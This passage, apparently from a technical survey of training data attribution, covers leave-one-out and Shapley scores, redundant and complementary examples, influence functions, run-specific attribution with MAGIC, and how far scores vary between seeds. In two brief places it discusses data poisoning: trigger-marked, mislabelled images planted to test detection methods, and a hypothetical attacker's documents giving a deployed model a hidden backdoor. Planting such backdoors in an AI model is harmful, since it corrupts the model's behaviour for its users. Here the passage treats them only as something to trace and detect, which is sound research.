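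Most low scores in the literature combine all of these effects. EK-FAC's low LDS on GPT-2 reflects crude curvature, the straight-line approximation, the difference between adjusting a model and retraining it, and noise in the retrained models. ASTRA helps separate these causes because Wang, Nguyen and colleagues ran it with the same formula and damping as EK-FAC. When both methods are applied to a single model, the gap between their scores comes only from the curvature calculation. The remaining gap between ASTRA's 0.5 and a perfect 1 has other causes, which a more accurate Hessian would not remove.

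## Redundant examples and examples that work only together

Even an exact answer to a fully specified what-if question may not identify a single responsible example. Suppose the same data always produce the same model, and we can retrain as often as we like. We ask the model which country a certain composer came from and score the behaviour 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if not. Only two training documents, A and B, are relevant to that question.

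Suppose A and B are interchangeable copies of a page that names the country. Removing only one leaves the other, so the model still answers correctly and each copy has a leave-one-out influence of 0. Yet removing both takes the measurement from 1 to 0. Now suppose A and B are complementary. A names the village where the composer was born, B gives the country the village is in, and the model needs both. Removing either one makes the model answer incorrectly, so each has an influence of 1, and the two influences add up to twice the total effect.

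The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide a joint effect. A document's Shapley value is the average change that occurs when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the documents. With two documents, one gets 1 and the other gets 0 in each order. The 1 goes to the first document added if they are interchangeable and to the last if they are complementary, so each averages 1/2 in both cases.

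*Data Shapley* (2019) proposed this score for training data on grounds of fairness. An example that never changes performance should score zero, two examples that always contribute equally should get the same score, and an example's score on a set of test points should be the sum of its scores on each point. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) explains that the Shapley value is the only score that meets these conditions if the scores must also sum to the total effect. But a developer who wants the model to lose the answer has to delete both documents if they are interchangeable and only one if they are complementary, even though the Shapley values are the same in both cases.

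Equal shares can also be unfair. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) describes a data seller who copies other people's work, adds nothing and collects half the value. It proposes a variant of Data Shapley that accounts for which data derive from which. Retraining cannot reveal this, because it depends on where the documents came from.

### Averaging over subsets

Leave-one-out influence measures what an example adds to all the rest of the data. Subset-averaged influence measures what it adds, on average, to a random selection of the rest. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate it by training many models on random subsets and comparing two groups of them:

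score = share of models with the example that answer correctly − share of models without it that do

Feldman and Zhang chose this score partly because it takes much less computation than leave-one-out influence. Each model is trained on a random subset that contains some examples and omits others, so the same models can be used to score every example. They trained 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data.

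In the composer case, we compute A's score by keeping each of the other examples with probability a. If the two documents are interchangeable, A makes a difference only when B is absent, so its score is 1 − a. If they are complementary, A makes a difference only when B is present, so its score is a.

| Score for each document | Interchangeable | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (a = 1) | 0 | 1 |
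| Subset-averaged, a = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Subset-averaged, a = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a = 0.9 the complementary documents score nine times as high as the interchangeable ones, and at a = 0.5 they score the same. The documents and the training procedure are identical in the two rows, so the scores depend on the choice of a, which is a convention. The Shapley value uses another convention, averaging the subset-averaged score over all values of a from 0 to 1. It equals the score at a = 0.5 when there are two documents, but can differ when there are more. With three interchangeable copies, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a score of 1/4 at a = 0.5.

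With k interchangeable copies, each one matters only when all the others are absent, so its score is (1 − a) to the power k − 1. Feldman and Zhang set a to 70%, which gives 0.3 for two copies and 0.09 for three. One of their main results comes from ImageNet, where they looked for pairs of a training image and a test image with an influence of at least 0.15. The pairs they found involved 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which had only one training image above the threshold. A test image that depended on any one of three interchangeable photographs would score about 0.09 with each, so it would not appear in the list. The result shows that many predictions depend heavily on a single photograph, which is what Feldman and Zhang wanted to know, but not how many depend on a larger group of similar ones.

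Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) extend this idea in *Datamodels*. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a trained model's output on one query from a list of which training examples were present. They used a linear function with one weight per example, and fitted it to 300,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and to 1.5 million more, each trained on a tenth. On new random subsets of the same size, its predictions correlated at over 0.99 with the classifiers' average outputs.

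Ilyas and colleagues also found that the size of the subsets affects which examples get large weights. If the subsets contain nearly all the data, for example, each photograph of a plane against a blue sky gets almost no weight because many similar ones are always present, even though their total effect is large. Small subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, and the fit then spreads the group's effect across its members. For one test image, they found a set of near-duplicates using the datamodel fitted to 10% subsets but not the one fitted to 50% subsets. Large subsets work better for an unusual image whose classification depends on only a few others. They therefore treat the subset size as a setting to adjust for the purpose.

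The weights of a linear datamodel also can't distinguish the two kinds of pair. Suppose A and B are each 1 if the corresponding document is present and 0 if not. At a = 0.5, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B when the documents are interchangeable and −0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B when they are complementary. The two fits have the same weights and differ only in the constant.

*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) addresses a related problem. When a regression curve passes exactly through a training point, removing that point does not change the curve, so even predictions right beside it stay the same. The method keeps all the inputs but starts with uninformative labels, gradually changes them to the real ones, and adds up each label's effect along the way. These contributions sum to the total change, but they depend on the starting labels, so this method too requires a choice of convention.

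### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers studied these problems long before machine learning. In 1973 David Lewis analysed causation by proposing that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Leave-one-out influence applies this test to training data. In Ned Hall's standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breaking depends on neither throw. This is called overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise, the case is called preemption.

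*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies both ideas to the components of neural networks. Researchers have found "backup" components that take over when another component is disabled, which is a form of preemption. Mueller warns that experiments that disable one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes.

Preemption can also happen during training. Suppose the model trains on copy A early and learns the composer's country from it. By the time it trains on copy B, its loss on that page is close to zero, so B's gradient is too, and B changes almost nothing. Without A, the model would have learned the same fact from B. Retraining without A, without B or without both therefore gives the same results as if both copies had contributed equally, so no score calculated from those results alone, whether leave-one-out, Shapley or subset-averaged, can distinguish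 preemption from overdetermination.

A definition of actual causes, the causes of one particular event, can do better. The best-known formal definitions come from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Under Halpern's 2015 version, a set of factors is a cause if changing them while holding some other factors at their actual values would have prevented the outcome, and if no smaller set would do. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls the fixed factors witnesses. In the preemption case, if we hold B's near-zero update fixed and remove A, the model's answer disappears, so A is a cause and B is not. This attribution is unique, but it requires a record of the training run and would be reversed if B had come first.

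The definition counts two copies that arrive together and contribute equally as a single cause with two parts, but it counts each of two complementary documents as a cause by itself. The Shapley value treats these cases alike. However, the definition doesn't always single out one set of examples. Suppose that ten documents state a fact and the model learns it from any three. Removing the fact requires deleting eight documents, and each of the 45 ways to choose those eight is a separate cause. There are even more minimal sufficient sets, the smallest collections that would teach the fact, with 120 in this example.

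Accounts of actual causation also disagree with one another. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) uses the example of Jane and Julie, who poison Bob. If each gives him a full lethal dose, they are like the interchangeable documents, and if each gives half a dose, they are like the complementary ones. The accounts disagree when Jane gives half a dose and Julie gives a full one. Under a test from legal theory, an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some sufficient set of conditions, and only Julie's act qualifies. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, both women are causes.

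Under Halpern's 2015 definition, whether Jane is part of the cause depends on what Julie could have done instead. If Julie could have given nothing, only Julie is a cause. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane is part of the cause too. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options. With training data, however, the alternative is part of what a counterfactual has to specify. Deleting a document and replacing it with a shorter version are different changes, so it is less surprising that different documents can count as causes in each case.

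*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes a degree of responsibility that some researchers use instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A factor's responsibility falls as more additional changes are needed before it makes a difference. The usual formula is 1 ÷ (1 + the number of additional changes). Each interchangeable document gets 1/2, because the other must be removed first, and each complementary document gets 1. Each of the ten documents gets 1/8, because seven others must be removed first, while its Shapley value is 1/10. Responsibility is useful for planning deletions, but it adds another convention for scoring individual examples.

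### How examples interact in real models

In the composer example, each document either determines the answer or has no effect, whereas effects in a neural network can be partial. Mueller acknowledges that when several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, so disabling one still measurably changes the output. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

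Whether two examples interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects, because effects that add up exactly on one scale may not on another. Suppose that each of two documents adds 4 to the log-odds of the correct answer, which start at −2. The probability of a correct answer is then 12% with neither document, 88% with one and 99.8% with both. Removing one document lowers the probability by 12 percentage points and removing both lowers it by 88, so the documents look redundant. If the log-odds start at −6 instead, the probabilities are 0.2%, 12% and 88%. Removing one document now lowers the probability by 76 points and removing both still lowers it by 88, so the same documents look complementary.

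The usual way to score a group of training examples with influence functions is to add up its members' scores, which assumes that the members do not interact. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this method on logistic regression in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and many of the groups were made up of similar examples. To their surprise, the predicted effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the effects measured by retraining. But the predicted effect sizes were often badly wrong, and usually too small.

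Koh and colleagues explained part of the underestimate by considering k copies of a single training point. To a good approximation in their models,

effect of removing all k copies = predicted effect ÷ (1 − k × h)

where h is roughly the share of the loss's curvature in that point's direction that one copy supplies. If h is 0.09, the prediction for removing one copy is about 9% too small. For removing ten copies it is ten times too small, because hardly any other data remain to hold the model in place. Different groups can have very different correction factors, so the ranking can fail as well as the sizes. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which some predictions even had the wrong sign. They could not explain why real datasets behaved so much better, and their results for logistic regression may not carry over to neural networks.

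Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for interactions. They estimate the change in parameters, δ, by summing the members' individual shifts, as usual, but then allow for curvature in the behaviour being measured:

effect of removing a group ≈ ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀ H_m δ

Here m is the measurement and H_m is its matrix of second derivatives. If the group has two members with shifts δ₁ and δ₂, the second term includes the product δ₁ᵀ H_m δ₂, which measures how similarly the two members affect the behaviour. Heo and colleagues show that in logistic regression, similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with different labels are complementary because together they locate the boundary between the classes.

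For the earlier training numbers 0, 0 and 6, the ordinary formula gave every example an influence of zero when the query's correct answer was 2. The new formula gives 0.22 for removing one of the zeros and 0.89 for removing both, four times as much. Retraining without them gives 0.5 and 8. The new formula captures an effect that the ordinary formula missed, but its estimates are still much too small because it uses a straight-line approximation of the parameter shift.

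Heo and colleagues tested the formula on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. For each combination they built 50 groups, usually of 400 examples, by picking a training example at random and adding the examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. They chose similar examples because adding up individual scores tends to fail for such groups. They then retrained the model from scratch without each group and measured the average test loss. The rank correlation between the summed scores and the measured results ranged from strong on one handwritten-digit task to almost none on the harder combinations. Including the interaction term improved the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67.

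They also used the formula to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, selecting 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. When examples are redundant, summing their separate effects underestimates the effect of removing them together and overestimates the effect of adding them together. For two interchangeable documents, the separate effects sum to 0 for removal and 2 for addition, but the true effect is 1 in both cases. Selecting the examples with the highest individual scores therefore tends to collect near-duplicates.

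| Selection method | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Average over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 63.00 |
| Highest individual influence | 19.35 | 57.31 |
| Influence with interactions | 52.69 | 66.85 |
| Similar internal representations | 58.44 | 61.09 |

The two influence methods differ only in the interaction term, so the gap between their results is good evidence that ignoring redundancy hurts performance. It is weaker evidence that the formula measures group effects accurately in a large language model, because Heo and colleagues compared its predictions with retraining only for the small models. On the maths problems, choosing text similar to the task worked better.

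### Whether groups have definite effects

A defender of attribution can reply that the effect in the composer example is definite, even though it is hard to divide. The model keeps the answer if either copy remains and loses it if both are removed. Experiments confirm that groups can have large effects. Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in all their high-influence pairs from CIFAR-100 together. Accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72% to 45%, averaged over 100 runs, and nearly all of the loss in overall accuracy came from those test images. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues could make the model misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images, chosen separately for each test image. Experiments that delete a whole data family, such as every worked arithmetic solution, rely on the same reasoning.

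This reply works for a group that someone has already specified, but the group's effect still depends on the rest of the data. If a model could learn long division from either worked solutions or computer code, removing either family alone would change nothing, just as with the two copies. A large effect also doesn't show that every member of the group mattered, since adding a million irrelevant documents to the two copies would leave the group's effect unchanged. Choosing the smallest group with that effect gives a unique answer for the composer, but for the fact stated in ten documents, all 45 sets of eight qualify.

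Attribution can handle redundant examples by describing the whole pattern. Suppose a model learned a fact from ten documents, any three of which would have been enough. That description is definite, and it correctly predicts whether the model would still have learned the fact after any of the documents were deleted. It doesn't give each document a share of the credit, but a developer can decide what to delete without knowing the shares. People designing a scheme to pay authors do need them, so they have to choose a rule for dividing the credit and justify it as fair.

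Researchers can't test every pair of documents for such patterns by retraining, because a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. In practice they have to start from likely groups, such as near-duplicates or documents on one subject. If they overlook a redundant source, a group that taught the model something can appear to have had no effect.

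## What one particular model learned from

The composer example relied on the assumption that the same data always produce the same model. For a neural network, this holds only if the seed and the data order also stay fixed. An example's run-specific influence is how the model would change if the same training run were repeated with only that example's weight changed.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why fixing the seed matters. Suppose a method predicts a model's output after some change to the data, and each retraining uses a new seed. The method's error then has two parts:

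average squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between seeds

A better method can reduce only the first part. Fixing the seed makes the second part zero, so any remaining change in the output comes from the change to the data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* similarly criticizes scores based on repeated retraining, because they are the same for every model that a training procedure produces and so cannot describe one model in particular.

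Deleting an example could shift every later example in the data order, so researchers keep the order fixed by leaving the example in place and multiplying its loss by zero. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) removes the example from one particular training step. The two methods are equivalent if training makes a single pass through the data, as it often does for large language models.

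### How a small change spreads through training

Let w be the weight of an example, normally 1, and let s be the rate at which the model's parameters respond to w. At the start of training s is zero, because the starting parameters do not depend on the data. Differentiating the update rule for plain gradient descent gives

new s = (I − ηH) × old s − ηg

where η is the learning rate, H is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and g is the example's own contribution to the batch gradient, which is zero when the example is not in the batch. The first term carries forward the effects of earlier steps, and the second adds the direct effect of this one. Applying the rule at every step is called unrolled differentiation. At the end, the dot product of s with the gradient of the query's measurement gives the example's run-specific influence, to first order.

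Training on the numbers 0, 0 and 6 shows how much this can depend on order. Suppose a one-parameter model starts at θ = 0, sees each number once and has a learning rate of 0.5. With the loss used earlier, half the squared difference, each step moves θ halfway to the current number. The scores below use the final θ as the measurement.

| Data order | Final θ | Influence of the 6 | Influence of the zeros, in order |
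|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 and −0.75 |
| 0, 6, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 and −1.5 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 and 0 |

In the first row, the 6 sets s to 3, and each later step halves it. In the second row, two identical examples have different scores. The first zero has no effect because θ is already 0, while the second lowers θ from 3 to 1.5. Wang, Song and colleagues point out that influence functions give identical examples identical scores because they use only the finished model. Similar examples also affect one another's influence. For instance, an early document on quantum computing has less influence on the final model if many similar documents follow it.

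Each score in the table equals the exact effect of removing that number alone, but adding scores together can give the wrong effect for removing several numbers. In the first row, the scores of the two zeros add up to −1.5. Without both zeros, θ would end at 3, so their true joint effect is −2.25.

### How MAGIC computes the scores

Working forwards would require a separate s for every training example, each as long as the model's list of parameters. MAGIC works backwards from the query and needs only one such list. Call it d, the rate at which the query's measurement responds to the parameters at a given point in the run. At the end of training, d is the ordinary gradient of the measurement. MAGIC then goes back through the run, doing two calculations at each step:

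contribution of an example in the batch = −η × (g · d)

earlier d = (I − ηH) × later d

An example's influence is the sum of its contributions, and one backward pass gives the scores of all the training examples for that query. In the first row of the table, d is 1 at the end of training, 0.5 one step earlier and 0.25 just after the training step on the 6. The 6 therefore contributes −0.5 × (−6) × 0.25 = 0.75, the same as before. For optimizers such as AdamW, the calculation also tracks the optimizer's running averages.

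The backward pass needs the model's state at every step, in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much space. MAGIC stores a few and recomputes the others. For a run of T steps, it stores about log T states and does computation equivalent to about T + T log T training steps. Quirke and colleagues also offer a version that avoids the extra log T factor by storing about √T states. In practice, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores a weighted combination of queries in a single pass and estimates the individual scores from the result. For 500 queries on an image classifier, exact scores had an LDS of 0.91, while the best estimate from 50 passes had 0.34.

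Even exact derivatives give only a straight-line approximation of what happens when data is fully removed. Ilyas and Engstrom tested this approximation by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining with everything else fixed. The LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best existing methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. Part of that gap may arise because those methods are usually designed to predict average behaviour over seeds. The approximation can also become less accurate when more data is removed. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, the LDS of exact scores fell from 0.91 to 0.78 for their image classifier, though it stayed above 0.99 for a fine-tuned language model.

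MAGIC also requires smooth training: a small change in an example's weight must change the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. AdamW, for example, divides by a square root whose slope approaches infinity near zero, so users of MAGIC add a small constant inside the root. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the examples used in those steps get no scores.

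### When only the final model is available

Developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen typically publish only the finished parameters. As Quirke and colleagues note, outsiders can then apply MAGIC only to fine-tuning that they do themselves. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that people with only the finished model cannot determine what an example contributed during training, but can still ask how sensitive the model is to that example.

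To measure that sensitivity, they train the finished model further, with and without the example, and average the difference over up to 100 random data orders. Comparing two further-trained models removes the effect of the extra training, which had confounded Basu and colleagues' test on ImageNet. On tabular data, gradient dot products often agreed well with this measure after a little further training, but less well as training went on. Influence functions agreed less closely but more steadily. Every method did much worse on images and text.

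Sensitivity and contribution can differ completely. If a model learned a fact from the first of two identical pages and nothing from the second (the case of preemption), both pages have the same gradient in the finished model. Any score that depends only on the finished model and the content of each page will therefore be the same for both. Distinguishing their contributions requires information about the training run that the final parameters alone don't provide.

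### Attribution while a model learns arithmetic

Ilyas and Engstrom's results come from an image classifier and from fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested whether MAGIC also works while a language model learns a skill from scratch. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on web text mixed with synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came from four data families: worked examples, in which a two-step problem is solved line by line; primitive facts, which are single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176; verbal procedures, which are descriptions of the steps in English; and code traces, in which the steps are written as a short program.

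The training data never included an addition followed by a multiplication. The test had 200 such problems, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The larger model solved all 200 after a third of its training, and the smaller one solved 189 by the end of its longest run. Models trained without arithmetic solved none, so the skill must have depended on the arithmetic data. The open question was whether MAGIC could identify which parts of that data the skill depended on.

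It could not do so over the full run of the smaller model, because the list d grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.45% multiplies a number by about 10⁵⁹, while 32-bit arithmetic cannot go much beyond 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Lee and colleagues then capped the size of d during the backward pass, which made every score finite, but the scores were no longer exact derivatives. Their LDS was only 0.17 on one seed and 0.22 on another. Each figure is based on 12 retrained models, too few to tell a weak correlation from none, but both are far below what MAGIC achieved in fine-tuning.

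Attribution worked much better over short windows of training. Starting from a saved version of the larger model, Lee and colleagues trained it for another 100 steps on new data and attributed only those steps. They did this at four points, when the model could solve 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the problems. For each window, they retrained from the same saved version 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the data in blocks of 512 tokens. The median LDS was 0.86 for the window that began at 17 problems and 0.99 for the other three. Plain gradient dot products at the starting point reached only 0.21 and 0.13 on the two windows where Lee and colleagues tried them.

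The window has to be short. In one series of tests on the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Scores were also worse with smaller batches, but the number of steps changed along with the batch size, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

These good scores explain less about the skill than they might seem to. The windows branched off the main run and used larger batches and a different learning rate, so they do not describe the steps the main run went on to take. Accuracy also rose by only a few problems within a window, so the scores explain a small fall in the loss, not the jump from solving nothing to solving nearly everything.

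Attribution over a window also doesn't measure the effect of data that came before it. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model trained on code then solved 130 problems, while the other solved 26. Windows within both arithmetic phases had an LDS above 0.99, but their scores could not show the advantage of training on code first.

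### Single blocks and whole families

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the blocks that mattered in one run would matter in another. They compared rankings of the same blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or the small constant in AdamW's square root. The rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds had correlations of 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

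The main reason is probably that the blocks' effects really did differ between runs, not that the estimates were bad. The estimates for windows with these variations often predicted the results of retraining the same window well, with an LDS of 0.84 even under a different optimizer. Chen and colleagues show that when effects add up, the LDS is roughly the correlation between the estimated scores and the true ones, so a high LDS means that the individual scores are about right for that run.

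The pattern across data families was much more stable. Lee and colleagues divided each family's share of the most helpful 5% of blocks by its share of all the data, so a ratio of 1 is what chance would give. They did the same for the most harmful 5%. These ratios measure local sensitivity, or how strongly single blocks from a family raise or lower the loss.

They measured net benefit separately, by deleting families. For each deletion, they took the model at the point where it could solve 17 problems, removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, and trained it on the rest for eight passes, using three seeds. The table gives the ratios for the window that began at the same point.

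| Data removed | Ratio in most helpful 5% | Ratio in most harmful 5% | Problems solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero. But the model solved nothing without them, so the average alone understates how much the family mattered. While thousands of worked examples remain, one more can push the loss slightly up or down, and these small effects largely cancel. Deleting the whole family removes what its members have in common.

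The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by helpful ratio as by how much worse the model does when each is deleted. The two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The harmful ratios also give the same order, so neither ratio alone can show whether a family helps, and Lee and colleagues needed the deletions to find out.

The score of zero without worked examples should be read with some caution, because only the worked examples used the test's format. Lee and colleagues' models were very sensitive to format. On one benchmark they solved up to 99% of problems written as formulas or step-by-step instructions, but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. A model trained without worked examples may therefore have lacked exposure to the format as well as the skill. The result for primitive facts is easier to interpret, since they share neither the test's format nor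 its two-step structure, and the model still solved 22 fewer problems without them. The gain from deleting web text is probably weak evidence about the effect of web text itself, because the deletion also raised the proportion of arithmetic in the remaining data.

### Two runs that learn the same skill

Suppose two models train on the same million documents with different random seeds, and both learn long division perfectly. Each run has its own exact influence scores, and the two models' lists of the thousand most influential documents do not overlap. Did the two models learn long division from different documents?

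One view is that models trained with different seeds did learn from different documents, because each model has its own causal history. Similarly, a student whose algebra textbook was chosen by coin toss still learned algebra from the book she got. The claim can be tested by repeating the first run with the same seed, but with its top thousand documents at zero weight, to see whether the model gets worse.

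How much this establishes depends on how much worse the first model gets. If it can no longer divide, its skill depended on those documents. If it still divides perfectly and its loss is only slightly higher, the documents influenced the model but were not its source for long division. Lee and colleagues' windows resemble the second case, because removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by about 1% or less. Their results therefore show that different blocks moved the loss in different runs, but not that the runs learned the skill from different sources.

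Chaotic training is a deeper problem for this view. Jordan found that a one-bit change can matter as much as a new seed. If so, removing any document could change the rest of training, and a cake recipe that appeared at a sensitive point might rank among the most influential documents for long division. Its score would correctly describe what would have happened without the recipe, but hardly anyone would say that the model learned division from it. A model's causal history contains many such events, and a high influence score does not distinguish them from the documents that taught the skill.

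The opposing view is that the two lists differ only because the models saw the data in different orders, and that the difference explains nothing. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, lean this way when they warn that an example's effect on a single run may be "noisy and idiosyncratic". Their method, SOURCE, estimates the average effect over data orders instead. On this view, both models can divide because the data contained plenty of long division, and it doesn't matter which documents moved the parameters most. An epidemiologist can likewise explain a flu outbreak by an office's poor ventilation without tracing who infected whom. Unlike a list of infections, that explanation also predicts what will happen in the next office.

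But an average over runs cannot explain a behaviour that only some runs acquire. Suppose an attacker's documents gave a deployed model a hidden backdoor, although most other seeds would have produced a harmless model. The documents' average effect might be small, but an investigator would still want to know that they had corrupted this model. They were a cause of the backdoor, because without them the same seed would have produced a model with no backdoor. A defender of the second view could say that the seed explains the difference, since all the runs had the same data, but this explains only why the runs differed from each other.

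The second view is therefore more convincing for long division, which both runs learned. The second run shows that a model could learn the skill from the data with little contribution from the documents at the top of the first run's list. For the backdoor, the history of the particular run is what matters, and the documents still caused it even if it was an accident.

### What a run-specific claim supports

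A run-specific score that has passed a retraining test supports a narrow claim about roughly how much higher or lower the model's loss on this query would have been if this run had given this block no weight and everything else had stayed the same. In practice, everything else may not stay exactly the same, because computer chips can round the same calculation differently from one run to the next. Deng and colleagues list this among the errors that also affect direct retraining, but they found it small.

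The statement does not predict results with a new seed. Given correlations of at most 0.09, a developer who removed the most helpful blocks from one of Lee and colleagues' windows and retrained with another seed should expect roughly the same effect as removing other blocks from the same families. It also does not apply to deleting a whole family, since the scores for worked examples averaged close to zero, yet deleting all of them was disastrous.

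Perfect run-specific scores from enough runs would still contain all the information needed to make predictions about new seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging the scores over many seeds gives an example's average effect, but that the average alone can't show what happened in any one run. Even one run of a large model is hard to score in full. The developer must have kept the data order and enough saved states to replay the training, and current evidence suggests that the scores may be reliable for only a few hundred steps of pretraining at most.

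## What models trained on the same data tend to learn from

Two models can learn the same skill even when the rankings of influential data from their training runs barely agree. To predict what a new model would learn, it makes more sense to measure an example's average effect over many seeds, or its effect on the distribution of models that a dataset can produce, than to rely on a single run. The number of runs needed depends on how much the attribution scores vary when only the seed changes.

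### How far scores move between seeds

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and scored the influence of each of 1,000 training images on each of 200 test images. When they changed only the starting weights, the new leave-one-out scores had a rank correlation of 0.037 with the old ones. They measured these scores by actual retraining, so approximation error does not explain the difference. For influence functions, the correlation was 0.014. When they changed only the data order, the correlations were 0.046 for leave-one-out and 0.066 for influence functions.

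Other methods were much more stable. Across starting weights, TracIn's scores had a correlation of 0.830, and representer point selection, which compares examples by their activations in the network's last hidden layer, reached 0.906. But stable scores can still be poor. On a second dataset, of handwritten letters, representer point selection failed to pick out training images that Karthikeyan and Søgaard had marked with a trigger and given false labels, even though its correlation across starting weights was 0.897. A version of TracIn that records the loss at every training step did find them, with a correlation of only 0.650.

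Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, asked whether an example's influence can be distinguished from seed noise. They used 150 training images and 900 test images of three digits, few enough to examine all 135,000 pairs. For each training image, they trained ten networks with it and ten without it, and kept the last five saved versions of each. They calculated a p-value for each pair, the probability of seeing an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true average were zero.

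The mean p-value was 0.331 when the starting weights varied and 0.025 when only the make-up of the batches varied. For 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, the mean p-values were 0.692 and 0.487. The starting weights were the larger source of noise in these experiments, and most effects on the photographs were indistinguishable from zero.

The p-values are rough. The test counts all 2,500 pairings of 50 models trained with the image and 50 trained without it as separate observations, which exaggerates the evidence. It also does not account for the starting weights the two groups shared, which hides some of the evidence. The p-values are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for deciding whether one image mattered. On the digits with varying starting weights, the cosine similarity between gradients had a mean p-value of 0.003, against 0.331 for retraining. Nguyen and colleagues call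 this overconfidence, because a score should not be much steadier than the effect it estimates.

Panda and colleagues, who had changed an image's influence score by swapping two training images, also tested whether a method selects the same examples when training is repeated with different seeds. They measured agreement by the Jaccard similarity, the number of examples that two runs both select divided by the number that either selects. Two lists of 100 examples that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all had low consistency. Scores can agree well over a whole dataset but less well on the top examples, which are the ones people act on. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiment, TracIn's rank correlation under reordering was 0.954, but the top tenths of two TracIn rankings shared only 79% of their images.

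### Expected influence and the runs it takes to measure

Karthikeyan and Søgaard proposed averaging the scores over many models. An example's expected influence is

expected influence = average measurement over runs with the example − average measurement over runs without it

where the runs differ in their seeds. A difference between two averages equals the average of the differences, so expected influence is also the average of the effects of removing the example from each run. Using the same seeds with and without the example can reduce the noise in an estimate, but it doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

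The noise is often much larger than the effect. Take the photograph that 36.2% of Jordan's networks classified correctly. Each run gives a 1 or a 0, with a variance of 0.362 × 0.638 = 0.231. If a researcher trains n networks with some training example and n without it, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

standard error = √(2 × 0.231 ÷ n)

Suppose that removing the example lowers the share of correct runs by one percentage point. For that effect to be twice its standard error, the researcher needs n = 8 × 0.231 ÷ 0.01², or about 18,500 runs with the example and as many without it. An effect half as large would require four times as many runs.

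Sharing seeds helps if runs with the same seed still end up alike after the removal. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, the number of runs needed falls by a factor of ten. Sharing seeds doesn't reduce the number of runs if training is so chaotic that any small change acts like a new seed, because the correlation is then near zero. Measuring the loss instead of counting correct answers can also help, because the loss can shift slightly even when the answer stays the same.

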